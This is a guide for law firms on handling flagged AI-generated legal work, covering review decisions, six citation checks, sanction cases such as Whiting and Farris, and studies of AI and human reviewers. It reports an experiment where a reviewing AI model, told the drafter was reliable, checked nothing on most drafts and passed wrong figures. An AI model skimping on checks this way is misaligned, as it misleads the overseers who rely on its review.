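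Some flags also lack a source that could settle them. A paralegal can compare a quotation with the judgment in minutes, but no single document shows that a brief has left out the leading case. Noticing that takes a lawyer who knows the field, so a flag of this kind should go to a specialist. James Bryan Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, calls the false quotation an error of commission and the missing case an error of omission. He argues that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work, which goes too far because a specialist will notice many missing cases without rewriting the brief.

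Finally, the supervising lawyer should search the flag register for similar entries. One wrong page number is probably a slip, but a fourth in a month from the same tool suggests a problem with the tool or the way people use it.

### The decision table

It is safer for a firm to describe the situations that lead to each result than to score each of these factors and add up the points. In a total score, a distant deadline or a small claim might offset a false citation in a filed brief. If a flag fits more than one row of this table, the lowest of those rows applies.

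| Result | When to choose it | Time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release: close the flag | A saved source already answers the doubt, or the drafter has removed the passage and no other copy remains | End of the working day | Supervising lawyer, or a deputy who did not write the passage |
| Check: review while drafting continues | The output is in an internal draft, a source can settle the doubt, and nobody will act on the draft before the review ends | Two working days, and always before the document leaves the firm | Reviewer |
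| Hold: lock the document until the review closes | The document is about to leave the firm, or someone may soon act on it in a way that is hard to undo | Lock within an hour; decide before half the working time to the deadline has gone, and within one working day at most | Supervising lawyer |
| Escalate: pass the flag on, keeping any hold in place | A court has the output, a client or opponent may have acted on it, no source can settle the doubt, similar flags exist, or the supervisor wrote or defended the passage | Pass on within an hour; first decision the same day | General counsel, or a senior specialist for a question of legal judgment |

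The time limits are proposals, since neither the ABA nor the SRA sets any. A firm can change them, but when a matter opens it should record in the file the name of each decider and a deputy for each. If the file says only "the supervising lawyer", two partners may each think it means the other. A sole practitioner makes the first three decisions herself and takes the fourth to an outside lawyer or a bar ethics helpline.

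In the earlier example, the partner's opponent emails at three in the afternoon to say that a case in her brief does not seem to exist. The brief is due at five the next day, ten working hours later on a nine-to-five schedule. Because it is about to leave the firm, she locks it by four. She must decide by noon the next day whether to keep the case, replace it, cut it or ask for more time, so that she has the afternoon for rewriting. If the associate's search also finds the case in advice on which the client may have acted, the partner passes the flag to the general counsel as well.

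Release should be rare, because it closes a flag without a new check. It is appropriate when a checking program keeps flagging a judgment that a reviewer has already found, read and saved for the same point. A drafter's assurance that the case is fine is not enough to justify release.

### When one error means checking more

A confirmed fabrication should trigger a check of the whole document. A drafter who reads the cases she cites will rarely leave an invented one in, so an invented case is strong evidence that she did not read the others either.

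A fabricated case in a draft brief is strong evidence that the drafter checked nothing. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drafts went unchecked, and that a fabricated case remains in 30% of the unchecked drafts and 1% of the checked ones. Then 30 unchecked drafts and 9 checked ones contain a fabricated case. The chance that a draft went unchecked is 10% before anyone finds an error, but 77% (30 in 39) once a reviewer finds a fabricated case. The reviewer should therefore assume that nobody has checked the rest of the draft.

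Judges widen their inquiries in the same way. In *Farris*, the judges became suspicious because Howe's main brief had the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results", and then found three false quotations. They ordered him to produce a copy of every authority he had cited, explain how he had checked them, and state whether he had used AI in the lower court. In another Sixth Circuit case, *Whiting*, a footnote in the opponent's brief led the judges to demand every authority in all the briefs of three related appeals. A firm that replaces only the flagged case may learn about the others from its opponents, as Goldberg Segalla did in *Jordan*.

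Invented quotations should count as fabrications even when the source is real, as all of Howe's were. So should a clear reversal of what a court decided. For example, Howe's brief said *United States v. Washington* overturned a longer sentence for a leading role in a crime, when the court had upheld it. A typing error should not trigger a wider check, nor should a reading on which competent lawyers could differ. The *Whiting* judges similarly left typing errors and sloppy citations out of their count.

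The wider check has to cover statements of fact as well as law, because a citation checker that looks up only cases would miss errors like two in *Whiting*. One brief cited a paragraph of the client's own complaint for the claim that people had to park on highways, but the paragraph did not mention it. Another cited an exhibit as proof that the city had frightened someone out of suing, but the exhibit contained no such evidence.

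A pattern of false authorities should trigger a check of the whole matter, including earlier filings, letters and advice. A workable definition of a pattern is confirmed false authorities in two documents, or three in a single document. Howe's main brief met that definition by itself because it contained three false quotations, two of which were also in his reply. The general counsel should decide how far the search goes and find out where else the same drafter has worked or the same tool has been used.

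If the team cannot finish the wider check before a deadline, it can file a shorter document citing only the authorities it has read.

### Proportionate or complete checking

The ABA committee's Opinion 512 requires lawyers to verify AI output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. Williams quotes a passage that allows a lawyer to check less when earlier testing gives her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, applies a stricter standard to court documents. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Judge John Bush (2026) wrote that no paper filed in any court should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified", whether it came from AI or anywhere else. He took the words from *Noland*, the California decision about invented quotations.

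*Whiting* arose from lawsuits over a 2022 fireworks show in Athens, Tennessee. The judges found more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact in briefs by the lawyers Van Irion and Russ Egli. One brief cited *Jones v. Hamilton County* for a rule that people without lawyers are exempt from a certain kind of sanction. The volume and page numbers led to unrelated cases from another court. The judges found a real decision called *Jones*, but it had upheld that sanction. They fined each lawyer $15,000 and ordered the two to pay the opponents' legal fees for all three appeals and double their costs.

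LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court did not expressly find that AI had produced the errors. Irion and Egli had refused to say whether it had. They called the court's order void and accused the judges of harassment, and Bush treated this as a reason for harsher penalties. The fines are therefore a poor guide to what one missed citation would cost. But Bush wrote that even a single fake case "can be sanctionable", and he denied that genuine authority for the same point would excuse it.

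Three weeks later, a different panel of the Sixth Circuit held in *Farris* that lawyers must carefully examine the accuracy of every citation. Howe had spent six hours adding to the AI's draft of his main brief but admitted that he had not verified it properly. Hours of editing do not verify a brief's citations unless someone opens the cases, and a firm that records only the hours spent will not know whether anyone did.

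The judges criticised Howe for leaving supervision of the AI's work to staff "rather than himself or another attorney". The words "another attorney" suggest that a second lawyer could do some of the checking, and Bush's phrase "a lawyer" leaves that possibility open too. In Delaware, Vice Chancellor Lori Will called the duty to verify "nondelegable" in *Leiske v. Kidd*. Steptoe quotes her as writing that counsel cannot meet it "by relying on a paralegal, much less on an artificial intelligence program". The lawyers in the two Sixth Circuit cases had not shown that a colleague read every authority, so the judges did not have to decide whether that would have been enough. Until a judge decides that question, the signing lawyer in the Sixth Circuit should read every authority herself, as she should in the Ninth.

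The conflict with Opinion 512 is narrower than it looks, because the opinion covers everything lawyers do with AI, from summarising emails to drafting contracts, while Bush's sentence covers only court papers. Opinion 512 also calls for lawyers to review citations before filing. The two may still disagree about whether a tool's good record can justify checking a court citation less thoroughly. A lawyer could argue from Opinion 512 that it can, but would be unwise to try this in the Sixth Circuit after *Farris*, in which the judges gave no credit for the reputation of Howe's software.

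Neither panel defined "read". A lawyer who cites a 60-page opinion for a routine standard probably doesn't need to study every page. She should read the cited passage, enough of the surrounding text to know whose view it expresses, and the result. Reading the result would have exposed the error about *Washington*.

#### Full and partial verification

When checking an output would be expensive, Williams gives the lawyer five options. The lawyer can decline the task, do it without the tool, or use the tool only on the parts she can test. She can also verify everything, even if that means redoing the work, or she can verify what she can, accept the risk on the rest, and certify the document. Williams thinks professional duties permit all five, though some may leave the lawyer liable.

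Partial verification is the hardest of these to reconcile with *Whiting*. It is defensible if "the rest" means questions such as whether the AI found every helpful case, which no lawyer can guarantee even after doing the research herself, but not if it means citations she has not opened. Williams would accept a different rate of fabricated citations in an exploratory memo than in a filed brief.

He also doubts that lawyers can yet check in proportion to the risk. They would need to know how often a particular tool fails at a particular task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reader is to notice them. He finds the evidence on these points inadequate, so a lawyer without test results must verify everything or take a significant risk. His conclusion narrows the disagreement between the two sides because, on current evidence, checking a court citation in proportion to the risk usually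 means checking it completely.

Williams is less convincing about *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 Mississippi case in which a lawyer filed hallucinated material despite a law firm policy requiring independent verification. He blames the policy for not specifying how much verification the tool and task required. But the lawyer may have ignored the policy, in which case a more detailed one would not have helped.

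#### The risk of not using AI

In England and Wales, a lawyer who avoids AI altogether because that seems safer than spending time on complete checking could also be negligent. On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on liability for harm caused by AI. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the country's most senior judges, chairs it, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026).

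The taskforce proposes asking whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank and specialism would have used AI in the same situation. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* quotes the taskforce's example of a solicitor in a large commercial case who does not advise the client to consider an AI-assisted tool for reviewing large volumes of documents. The taskforce also considers that a professional who does not oversee an AI system's outputs is likely to be negligent, and that someone must test the system sufficiently for the task before it is used.

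The UKJT Legal Statement gives lawyers little reason to hurry a citation check. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that the statement is not legally binding. The statement's example also concerns a long-established use of software. A solicitor who follows it would recommend software to sort a million emails, but would not have to let a chatbot write her argument. Solicitors Journal's *Generative AI and solicitors' professional indemnity risks* treats AI in document disclosure as raising different issues from tools that generate text.

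Proportionate checking suits document review, where nobody can read a million emails to check the software that sorts them, so the parties rely on a measured error rate. Williams does not think a single invented case in a court filing is comparable to a search that misses 5% of the relevant documents. A competent search can still miss some documents, but a brief that cites an invented case contains a false statement, however accurate its other citations are.

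Clients are also pressing firms for savings from AI. Steptoe cites a survey of 657 in-house lawyers in which 59% reported no savings from their law firms' use of AI and 61% planned to press for changes in pricing and delivery. If checking takes all the time the tool saved, the firm may struggle to bill for both the tool and the checking. It therefore needs a way to decide which checks are worth the time.

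### What a check is worth

A standard rule from economics is to check when the probability of an error, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of checking:

p × L > C

Here p is the probability that the passage is wrong, L is the loss if the error goes uncorrected, and C is the cost of the check. The check pays for itself when p is greater than C divided by L. For illustration, ten minutes of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour costs about $67. That is worth spending to avoid a $40,000 loss if the chance of an error is above about 0.17%, or one in 600, but for a $500 loss the chance must be above about 13%.

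The simple rule assumes the check always finds the error. If a hurried reader finds only 80% of errors, the value of the check falls by a fifth, and the two thresholds rise to about 0.21% and 17%.

A loss of $40,000 is high for a fine alone, but plausible once the lawyer adds the opponent's fees, the unpaid hours spent answering the court, and lost business. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* lists 2026 penalties of $2,500 for a lawyer in a New Orleans appeal, a total of $12,000 in *Lexos*, and $15,000 each for Irion and Egli.

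A flag greatly changes the sum. In the earlier example of a citation checker, about 42% of flagged citations were false, against about 1.6% of the others. The expected losses, to set against a $67 check, are:

| Citation | Chance that it is false | Expected loss in a court brief ($40,000) | Expected loss in an internal memo ($500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 42% | $16,800 | $210 |
| Not flagged | 1.6% | $640 | $8 |

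In the memo, it makes sense to open the flagged cases and leave the others until someone wants to use them. In the brief, every case is worth opening, so the rule is consistent with the Sixth Circuit's position.

The expected-loss rule and Rule 11 lead to different results when the stakes are small. Suppose a lawyer is writing a brief in a dispute over $3,000. She puts her possible loss at $500 and the chance that a citation is false at 2%. The expected loss is $10, so under the expected-loss rule she would not read the cited case. But by signing the brief she certifies that she made a reasonable inquiry, however small the dispute, and Rule 11 does not let her skip the reading and risk a fine instead.

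Her $500 also leaves out the harm to other people. The judge and the opponent would spend hours looking for a case that does not exist, and her client would suffer too. Bush wrote that the judges now viewed the cases of Irion's and Egli's clients with scepticism and had to independently verify everything the two lawyers wrote. The 2% is also a guess, because she has no reliable figure for her tool on that kind of question.

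She can also avoid the $67 cost by deleting the citation, which is probably the better choice if the case isn't worth ten minutes of reading.

A lawyer defending the cost rule could quote Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeal judge, in *Szabo Food Service, Inc. v. Canteen Corporation* (1987). A catering company that had lost a contract to supply food to a Chicago jail sued the county and the winning bidder, alleging racial discrimination among other things. Easterbrook wrote that the investigation Rule 11 requires depends on the time available and the likelihood of finding something important, and that the rule "does not require steps that are not cost-justified".

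He was discussing how thoroughly an earlier version of Rule 11 required the company to investigate the facts before suing. In the same opinion he ordered the lower court to impose a sanction for the company's constitutional argument, because its lawyers had ignored contrary Supreme Court decisions. Judge Richard Cudahy dissented from that part, fearing that such close scrutiny would punish lawyers with limited research or resources. That worry is fair for a sole practitioner who misses an opposing case, but much less so for one who cites a case without opening it.

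The cost rule is more useful once the signing lawyer has read the authorities. For example, it can help her decide whether to pay for a second opinion on a difficult case. A $600 opinion is worth buying if it has more than a 1.5% chance of preventing the same $40,000 loss.

### Overriding a hold

Overriding a hold means sending or filing a document while a flag on it is still open. The general counsel should decide whether to override, or in a smaller firm, a partner who has not worked on the matter. The drafter should have no say, and the supervising lawyer should not decide alone, because she is under pressure from the client and the deadline. A sole practitioner should call another lawyer if she can.

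Nobody should be able to override a hold on a court document when the open question is whether an authority exists, whether a quotation is accurate, or whether the signing lawyer has read the source. In an emergency, such as an application to stop an eviction the next morning, the signing lawyer can file with the authorities she has read and ask the court for permission to add others later. She has more leeway on the facts, where Easterbrook's point about the time available applies. She can allege what a quick inquiry supports and identify what she is still investigating. If the only question is how to interpret a case she has read, the supervising lawyer can settle it and close the flag without an override.

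Overrides are therefore mainly for advice and letters, when delay would hurt the client more than the possible error. Before the document goes out, the person who allows it should record:

- what remains unresolved, and what the reviewer has checked so far;
- why waiting would be worse;
- what the firm has told the recipient about the doubt;
- who will finish the review, and by when;
- their own name and the time.

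The note can be short. For a tenant about to lose the right to renew a lease, it might read: "The client must give notice by 4 p.m. today. The reviewer has read clause 9 and agrees that email notice is valid, but cannot find the 2024 amendment mentioned in the draft. I have told the client this and advised sending a copy by courier as well. The reviewer will finish by noon tomorrow." The client gets the advice in time, knows what is uncertain, and has a cheap precaution against it.

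A judge may ask about the note, just as a judge may ask about entries in the flag register. Irion and Egli claimed that privilege excused them from explaining how they had checked their citations. Bush disagreed, holding that explaining whether and how someone checked a brief's citations reveals neither legal advice nor work product.

The general counsel should also count the overrides every few months. If most of them come from one team, that team's drafts are probably reaching the reviewer too late, and an earlier internal deadline would help more than another reminder to check.

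## Checking a flagged output step by step

A reviewer saves the flagged output with its sources, tests it in a fixed order and records one of four findings. She first checks whether the cited authority exists, which usually takes a few minutes, so that she doesn't study the reasoning of a nonexistent case. She finishes by checking whether the draft omits anything that hurts the client's case, which can take half a day.

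An invented example shows how the checks work. A bakery emailed its flour supplier to end a contract that requires notice by registered letter, and the supplier is suing for the remaining months' payments. An associate used an AI research tool to draft the bakery's brief, which claims that an email ends a contract even when the contract requires a letter. The brief cites *Orrin Foods v. Lasky Freight* and quotes the court: "The email told Lasky everything that a letter would have told it." A colleague flags the passage because the rule sounds too generous. In this example, *Orrin* is a real decision and the quotation is accurate, but the court held that an email does not end a contract that requires a letter.

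### Saving the output and choosing the reviewer

Before anyone edits the draft, the reviewer saves the flagged version with the prompt and sources that the flag register requires. Running the prompt again later is no substitute, because the tool may give a different answer. Williams notes that AI models change continuously and that performance is often unstable even within one named version.

The prompt can also show the reviewer what to check. The bakery's associate had typed, "Find authority that email notice is enough even if the contract requires a letter." Because the associate supplied the rule himself, the reviewer has a reason to doubt the rule as well as the citation.

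The supervising lawyer assigns a reviewer who knows contract law and did not draft the passage. The reviewer should read *Orrin* before hearing the associate's explanation, which may lead her to read the same meaning into the judgment.

### The six checks

The reviewer answers these questions in order:

1. Does the authority exist?
2. Is the quotation exact?
3. Does the source support the proposition?
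4. Is it still good law?
5. Do the facts match the record?
6. Has the draft left out anything adverse?

She checks that the authority exists by opening the judgment in a legal database and comparing the parties, court and year with the draft. If she can't find it, she searches by party name, tries a second database and the court's own records, and asks the drafter for his copy. She should not treat a citation in a later decision as proof that the case exists. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, describes an appeal over nonexistent cases that the filing lawyer had missed and the trial court had relied on in its order. A reviewer who found the cases cited in that order and looked no further would have approved them.

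Next she compares the quotation word by word with the official text. Lawyers at a ten-lawyer firm missed this step in *Pennantia v. Rose Cay Maritime*, a federal case in New York. According to their explanation, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reminder* (2025), lead counsel had confirmed in LexisNexis that the cited cases were real and relevant, but nobody had checked the quotations against the opinions. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* reports a similar admission from a lawyer who had reviewed cases "generally to confirm their applicability". Such lawyers could honestly tell a supervisor that they had checked the cases, so the register should record the quotation check separately.

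*Orrin* is a real case, and the quotation is exact. Before rereading the brief, the reviewer writes down what the court decided: "Orrin sent notice by email. The contract required a letter. The court held that the email did not end the contract. Lasky won." In the opinion, the sentence after the quotation begins "But the parties agreed on a letter." If she had gone straight from the quotation back to the brief, she might have accepted the brief's claim, because the quotation is accurate and on the right subject.

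Most misreadings are less obvious than this one, so the reviewer should also ask whether "may" became "must" in the brief, whether the court needed the point to reach its result, and whether the facts of the case were close enough to the client's.

She continues after the failed check because *Orrin* may now count against the client. Under Model Rule 3.3, a lawyer must tell the court about a decision from the controlling jurisdiction that she knows is directly adverse, unless the opponent has already done so. If *Orrin* is such a decision, removing the citation would correct the original breach, but she would commit another if she didn't disclose the case.

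To check whether *Orrin* is still good law, she looks it up in a citator and reads any later decision that limits it on this point. For a statute, she reads the current text and checks when each amendment took effect. AI systems can state outdated law with high confidence. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three of them on 60 cases about Indian contract law, including a change that reduced judges' discretion over whether to order a party to perform a contract. Meta AI often applied the old rules, yet its average stated confidence was 9.1 out of 10. The rate of high-confidence errors was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. Newer models may do better, but a tool's stated confidence does not replace looking up the current law.

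The reviewer then compares the brief's factual claims with the record, meaning the evidence and documents before the court. The bakery's brief says that the supplier "acknowledged the email the same day" and cites an exhibit. The exhibit exists and has the right date, but it is an automatic out-of-office reply. *Judge* (Mealey's, 2026) reports a case in which similar errors reached the court. A federal judge in California ordered a lawyer to explain how three court documents came to contain erroneous quotations and references to the complaint. She had declared under penalty of perjury that she had used AI in limited ways or not at all.

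Finally, she looks for authority against the passage by searching for the opposite proposition in her own words, starting with the courts whose decisions bind the judge. Williams cites a New York judge who named "jurisdictional slippage", such as ignoring controlling appeal decisions, as a major problem in AI-generated filings. No search can prove that no contrary authority exists, so she sets a time limit based on how important the passage is and records what she searched for.

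A search for adverse authority can also find a useful case. The bakery's reviewer finds *Bell Dairy v. Crane* (also invented), in which the court excused the missing letter because the recipient had previously accepted two notices by email.

The reviewer should link each citation to the saved copy of its source so that the signing lawyer can open the cases without logging in to a database. In a commentary for Above the Law, Ken Crutchfield recalls that most of the audience at a legal research conference had met partners who did not know their Westlaw or Lexis passwords. He also warns that a missing link may mean the case does not exist.

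### The four findings

| Finding | When to record it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The passage passes all six checks as written | The supervising lawyer lifts the hold |
| Corrected | The passage passes after changes, and any new authority has been through all six checks | The supervising lawyer lifts the hold on the new wording, and the drafter corrects other copies |
| Withdrawn | Nobody can support the passage, or it is not worth the time to check | The drafter removes every copy; the reviewer checks that the argument still stands and whether adverse authority needs disclosing |
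| Unresolved | A source is unavailable, or a disagreement remains after everyone has read the sources | The hold stays while the supervising lawyer decides whether to reword the passage, remove it or escalate |

The reviewer records the bakery's passage as "corrected". The brief now describes *Orrin* accurately, relies on *Bell Dairy* for an exception, and calls the supplier's message an automatic reply. She should not record "confirmed" for a passage that needed even a small repair, because the register would then understate how often the tool makes mistakes. She also needs an "unresolved" option. Otherwise, a reviewer who runs out of time may be tempted to confirm a passage that she has only failed to disprove.

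### A short version for summaries and advice

A contract summary usually cites no cases, so the reviewer checks it against the contract itself. Before reading the summary, she lists the contract terms that matter to the client. She then reads the summary and marks each term as present, partly present or missing. Finally, she traces each statement in the summary to a clause and checks whether the clause supports every word.

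She needs both comparisons because a summary can mislead without containing a false statement. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that a summary built only from statements in its source can reverse the meaning by leaving others out. It also cites a study of AI summaries in medical records that found hallucinations in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. A lease summary might correctly report that the tenant can leave on 30 days' notice but omit a later clause that removes this right for the first two years. She would miss the problem if she only traced the statement back to its clause, but would find it by checking the summary against the list of important terms.

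*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that does much of this checking automatically. It contains nine transcripts of depositions (sworn testimony that lawyers take before trial), averaging about 3,760 lines each. A language model extracts the key facts with their page and line numbers, and the software marks each fact as fully present, partially present or missing from the summary. It also checks the summary's citations. In one example, the summary described a $10 million life insurance policy. The cited testimony supported the sum but did not specify life insurance, so the prototype marked the citation as insufficient.

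Farzi and colleagues demonstrate the software but report no experiment with users, so we don't know whether lawyers catch more errors with it. A language model also writes the list of facts, and the software can't report a fact as missing if the model left it off the list. For a contract, a lawyer should list the most important terms herself.

An advice memo may contain statements of law with no source. The reviewer underlines each statement the client is likely to act on, finds the authority for it and runs the six checks on that authority. If the memo gives 30 June as the deadline for a tenant's notice, the reviewer finds the rule, looks up the start date in the signed lease and recalculates the deadline. The reviewer also checks that the facts assumed in the memo match those the client gave.

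### When the reviewer and the drafter disagree

The bakery's associate admits that he misread *Orrin*, but now wants to write that *Bell Dairy* settles the case. The reviewer thinks this goes too far because the recipient in *Bell Dairy* had accepted two emailed notices, while the flour supplier had accepted only one, about a delivery date. The reviewer can confirm both counts from the judgment and the exhibits, but these documents don't establish whether one notice is enough.

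The two lawyers should write down each point on which they differ and decide whether a source could settle it. If one could, they should follow the source, regardless of who is senior. The drafter marks the words he relies on, and if he cannot find any, the passage has to change. The reviewer must also point to words in the source, since her memory of a case is not evidence. Legal Cheek (2025) reports a comparison of legal research in which AI tools averaged 80% for accuracy and lawyers 71%, so a reviewer who contradicts the tool from memory could easily be wrong.

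The supervising lawyer reads the marked passages herself and decides whether one accepted email is enough, which is a question of judgement. Williams observes that the correct answer to a legal task is rarely beyond dispute, because it can depend on the jurisdiction, existing doctrine and the client's strategy. Under Rule 5.2, the associate may follow the supervising lawyer's reasonable answer to an arguable question. Weaker wording often resolves the disagreement, and here both lawyers could accept that *Bell Dairy* "supports" the bakery's position.

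Sometimes the supervisor can't decide before the deadline, perhaps because the specialist she wants to consult is away. The finding is then "unresolved", and the passage stays out of the brief. The register entry should state the exact question, each lawyer's view and the passage behind it, what the supervisor did with the document, and who will return to the question and when. For example:

"The drafter and reviewer disagree about whether one accepted email excuses the letter under *Bell Dairy*. The drafter says it does, because paragraph 33 requires only acceptance. The reviewer says it doesn't, because paragraph 31 relies on repeated conduct. The supervisor removed the sentence from today's brief and will ask the contracts team by Friday."

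If someone proposes the same argument in a later brief, the next reviewer can start from those two paragraphs.

### A second AI model as reviewer

A second AI model can compare a long contract with its summary in minutes and without fatigue. It can also suggest opposing arguments, which the reviewer can use to search for adverse authority. Its objections are worth investigating, although GPT-5's results in Liu's benchmark suggest that many will be false alarms.

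Approval from a second model is much weaker evidence. Different models learn from much of the same text, so they may repeat the same misreading. They may also receive the same incomplete source. If the research tool retrieved only the paragraph of *Orrin* that contains the quotation, a second model working from that paragraph could approve the bakery's claim without seeing the sentence that contradicts it.

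Adding models helps less the more their mistakes overlap. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI-written propositions are false. A second model approves 30 of the false ones and 855 of the 900 sound ones, so 3.4% of what it approves is false. If a third model is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, it approves about 9 of those 30 and 812 of the 855, which cuts the share to 1.1%. But if it misses most of the same errors as the second model and approves 24 of the 30, the share falls only to 2.9%. A firm rarely knows how much the models' mistakes overlap. *Flow-by-Flow* concludes that cross-checking by several models reduces errors without eliminating them, and that someone must still establish whether the AI reviewer's judgement is correct. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla dealt with a lawyer whose false citations had reportedly survived three rounds of AI review.

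A reviewing model may also check too little if told that the draft is reliable. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested this with short financial briefs, each containing nine figures about three companies, and put one wrong figure into 30% of the drafts. The reviewer, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up the companies' official accounts one line at a time. When Lijo told it the true error rate, it made lookups on all 40 drafts and no wrong figure got through. When he told it that the drafter erred only 3% of the time, it made no lookups on 29 of the 40, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

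In a third set of 40 reviews, Lijo told the model to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this did little to help. In 26 of them, the model called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. Across all three sets, the model corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so all the failures came from not looking up those lines.

The prompt explains part of this result. Lijo had assigned costs to lookups and missed errors, and at those costs a full check was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, so a model that relied on the 3% figure was following the prompt's arithmetic. The experiment was also small, tested one reviewing model and did not involve legal work. Even so, a firm can easily avoid the problem by telling the model to open every source and leaving out any praise of the drafter or the tool.

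The reviewer should give the second model the full judgment, withhold the first model's explanation, and ask for the strongest reasons why the judgment does not support the proposition. The model must quote the exact words and give the paragraph number for each reason so that she can find them. In Verma's tests, GPT-5 supplied supporting text that was not on the cited page. Reviewers may therefore use a model to raise flags, but only someone who has read the source should close them.

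Clients may also offer agreement between chatbots as proof. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, analysed 153 accounts, posted on Reddit, of using AI for legal advice. A minority described comparing answers from several models, while most mentioned no check. If a client says that three chatbots disagree with the firm's advice, the reviewer should ask which source the chatbots relied on and read it.

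### How well people catch AI errors

Human review is the main safeguard in this procedure, but Williams found that existing studies of legal AI do not measure how often reviewers catch errors. He expects reviewers to spot fabricated citations but struggle with misinterpretations and omissions. This prediction fits the court cases, but he did not test it. The closest experiments measure the quality of work people produce with AI, and most participants were students.

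In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned upper-level law students to complete six legal tasks with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or without AI. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports a sample of 127 students at two American universities. According to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), productivity rose by 38% to 140% on five of the tasks. Work done with Vincent AI contained hallucinations at about the same rate as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones. The students evidently missed some of these errors, but the reported results do not show how many they caught. Both tools are also old by late-2026 standards.

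A second randomised trial, with about 100 law students at Minnesota, helps show when to use AI. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that one group used AI at key stages of a legal memo while the other did most of the work without it. AI improved the students' synthesis of legal materials by 50% to 70%. When everyone then wrote an analysis without AI, the students who had used it earlier still did better. At the end, everyone revised their memos with AI. Weaker drafts often improved, but some stronger ones got worse.

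This is one more reason to recheck a passage after a late AI edit. The trial does not show whether AI reviews better than a hurried lawyer. In a reply on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026), the researchers said they had not tested this and acknowledged that their highly structured tasks were artificial.

The clearest figures on over-reliance come from an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Lijo summarises. Management consultants attempted a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly.

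| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 alone | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 with an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

The consultants with GPT-4 finished sooner and were wrong more often, and those who had also received an overview of prompting did worst. A lesson in writing prompts may therefore not teach a firm's lawyers to catch errors. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or, as Lijo points out, they may have checked little because a mistake in an experiment had few consequences for them. The published data can't separate the two explanations. A lawyer who signs a court document has more to lose and might check more carefully.

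### *Hill v. Foundation Media* and the training of reviewers

A man without a lawyer brought *Hill v. Foundation Media*, a copyright case, in the federal court in Manhattan. Judge Arun Subramanian dismissed it on 22 September 2026. Two days later, he ordered the winning defendant's lead lawyer to declare whether anyone had used AI to prepare a brief, and whether certain quotations and a citation had come from unchecked AI use. His standing order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Warns Lawyers About Using ChatGPT, But Doesn't Prohibit Such Use*, already required lawyers to "personally confirm for themselves the accuracy" of AI research.

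According to Duane Morris, Subramanian imposed no sanctions in his order of 29 September and hoped that the lawyer mainly responsible would not be punished. He called the episode a "wakeup call" and told lead lawyers who use AI to confirm that someone has double-checked every citation, quotation and legal proposition. In advisory remarks on training, he warned that over-reliance on AI may stunt young lawyers' development and ultimately harm clients. He also cautioned clients against demanding AI-assisted briefs merely to save money.

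The evidence for his warning is limited. IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* reports an interview study of 16 senior leaders at commercial law firms, which concluded that dependence on AI was impairing professional judgement, particularly among juniors. These are managers' impressions, and the researchers did not test any juniors. In the Minnesota trial, by contrast, early use of AI improved the students' later unaided work. But the trial covered one short sequence of tasks, and Subramanian was concerned about the effect of years in which juniors seldom research a question for themselves.

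A firm can use the third check, on whether the source supports the proposition, to train juniors without banning AI from first drafts. The firm gives the junior the judgment before she sees the AI-written passage and asks her to write two sentences on what the court decided and why. She then compares her sentences with the draft and discusses any difference with the reviewer. In the bakery's case, she would have read that Lasky won before she saw the brief's claim that an email was enough.

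## Sampling: reviewing outputs in large numbers and testing the procedure itself

A reviewer can check every citation in a brief, but not every decision an AI tool makes when it sorts documents for a lawsuit. In discovery, which English lawyers call disclosure, each side searches its own files and hands over the documents that bear on the case. A lawyer who spent one minute on each of 100,000 sorted documents would need 1,667 hours, or about ten months of full-time work, to read them all. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, cites a Kansas case in which handling 322,524 documents from start to finish cost almost $792,000.

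Reading everything would not guarantee a correct result either. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents. In a newer study they mention, people found about 55% and a generative AI system found 96%. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, a company that sells such a system, so a firm should measure how the tool performs on its own documents by having lawyers read a random sample of them.

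### What a sample can show

The overturn rate is the share of AI decisions that a human reviewer changes. If a lawyer reads 500 of the tool's decisions and changes 20, the overturn rate is 4%. That figure counts both irrelevant documents that the tool selected and relevant ones that it left out, but an opponent cares mostly about the relevant ones left out. Elusion measures only these errors, as the share of relevant documents among the ones the AI set aside.

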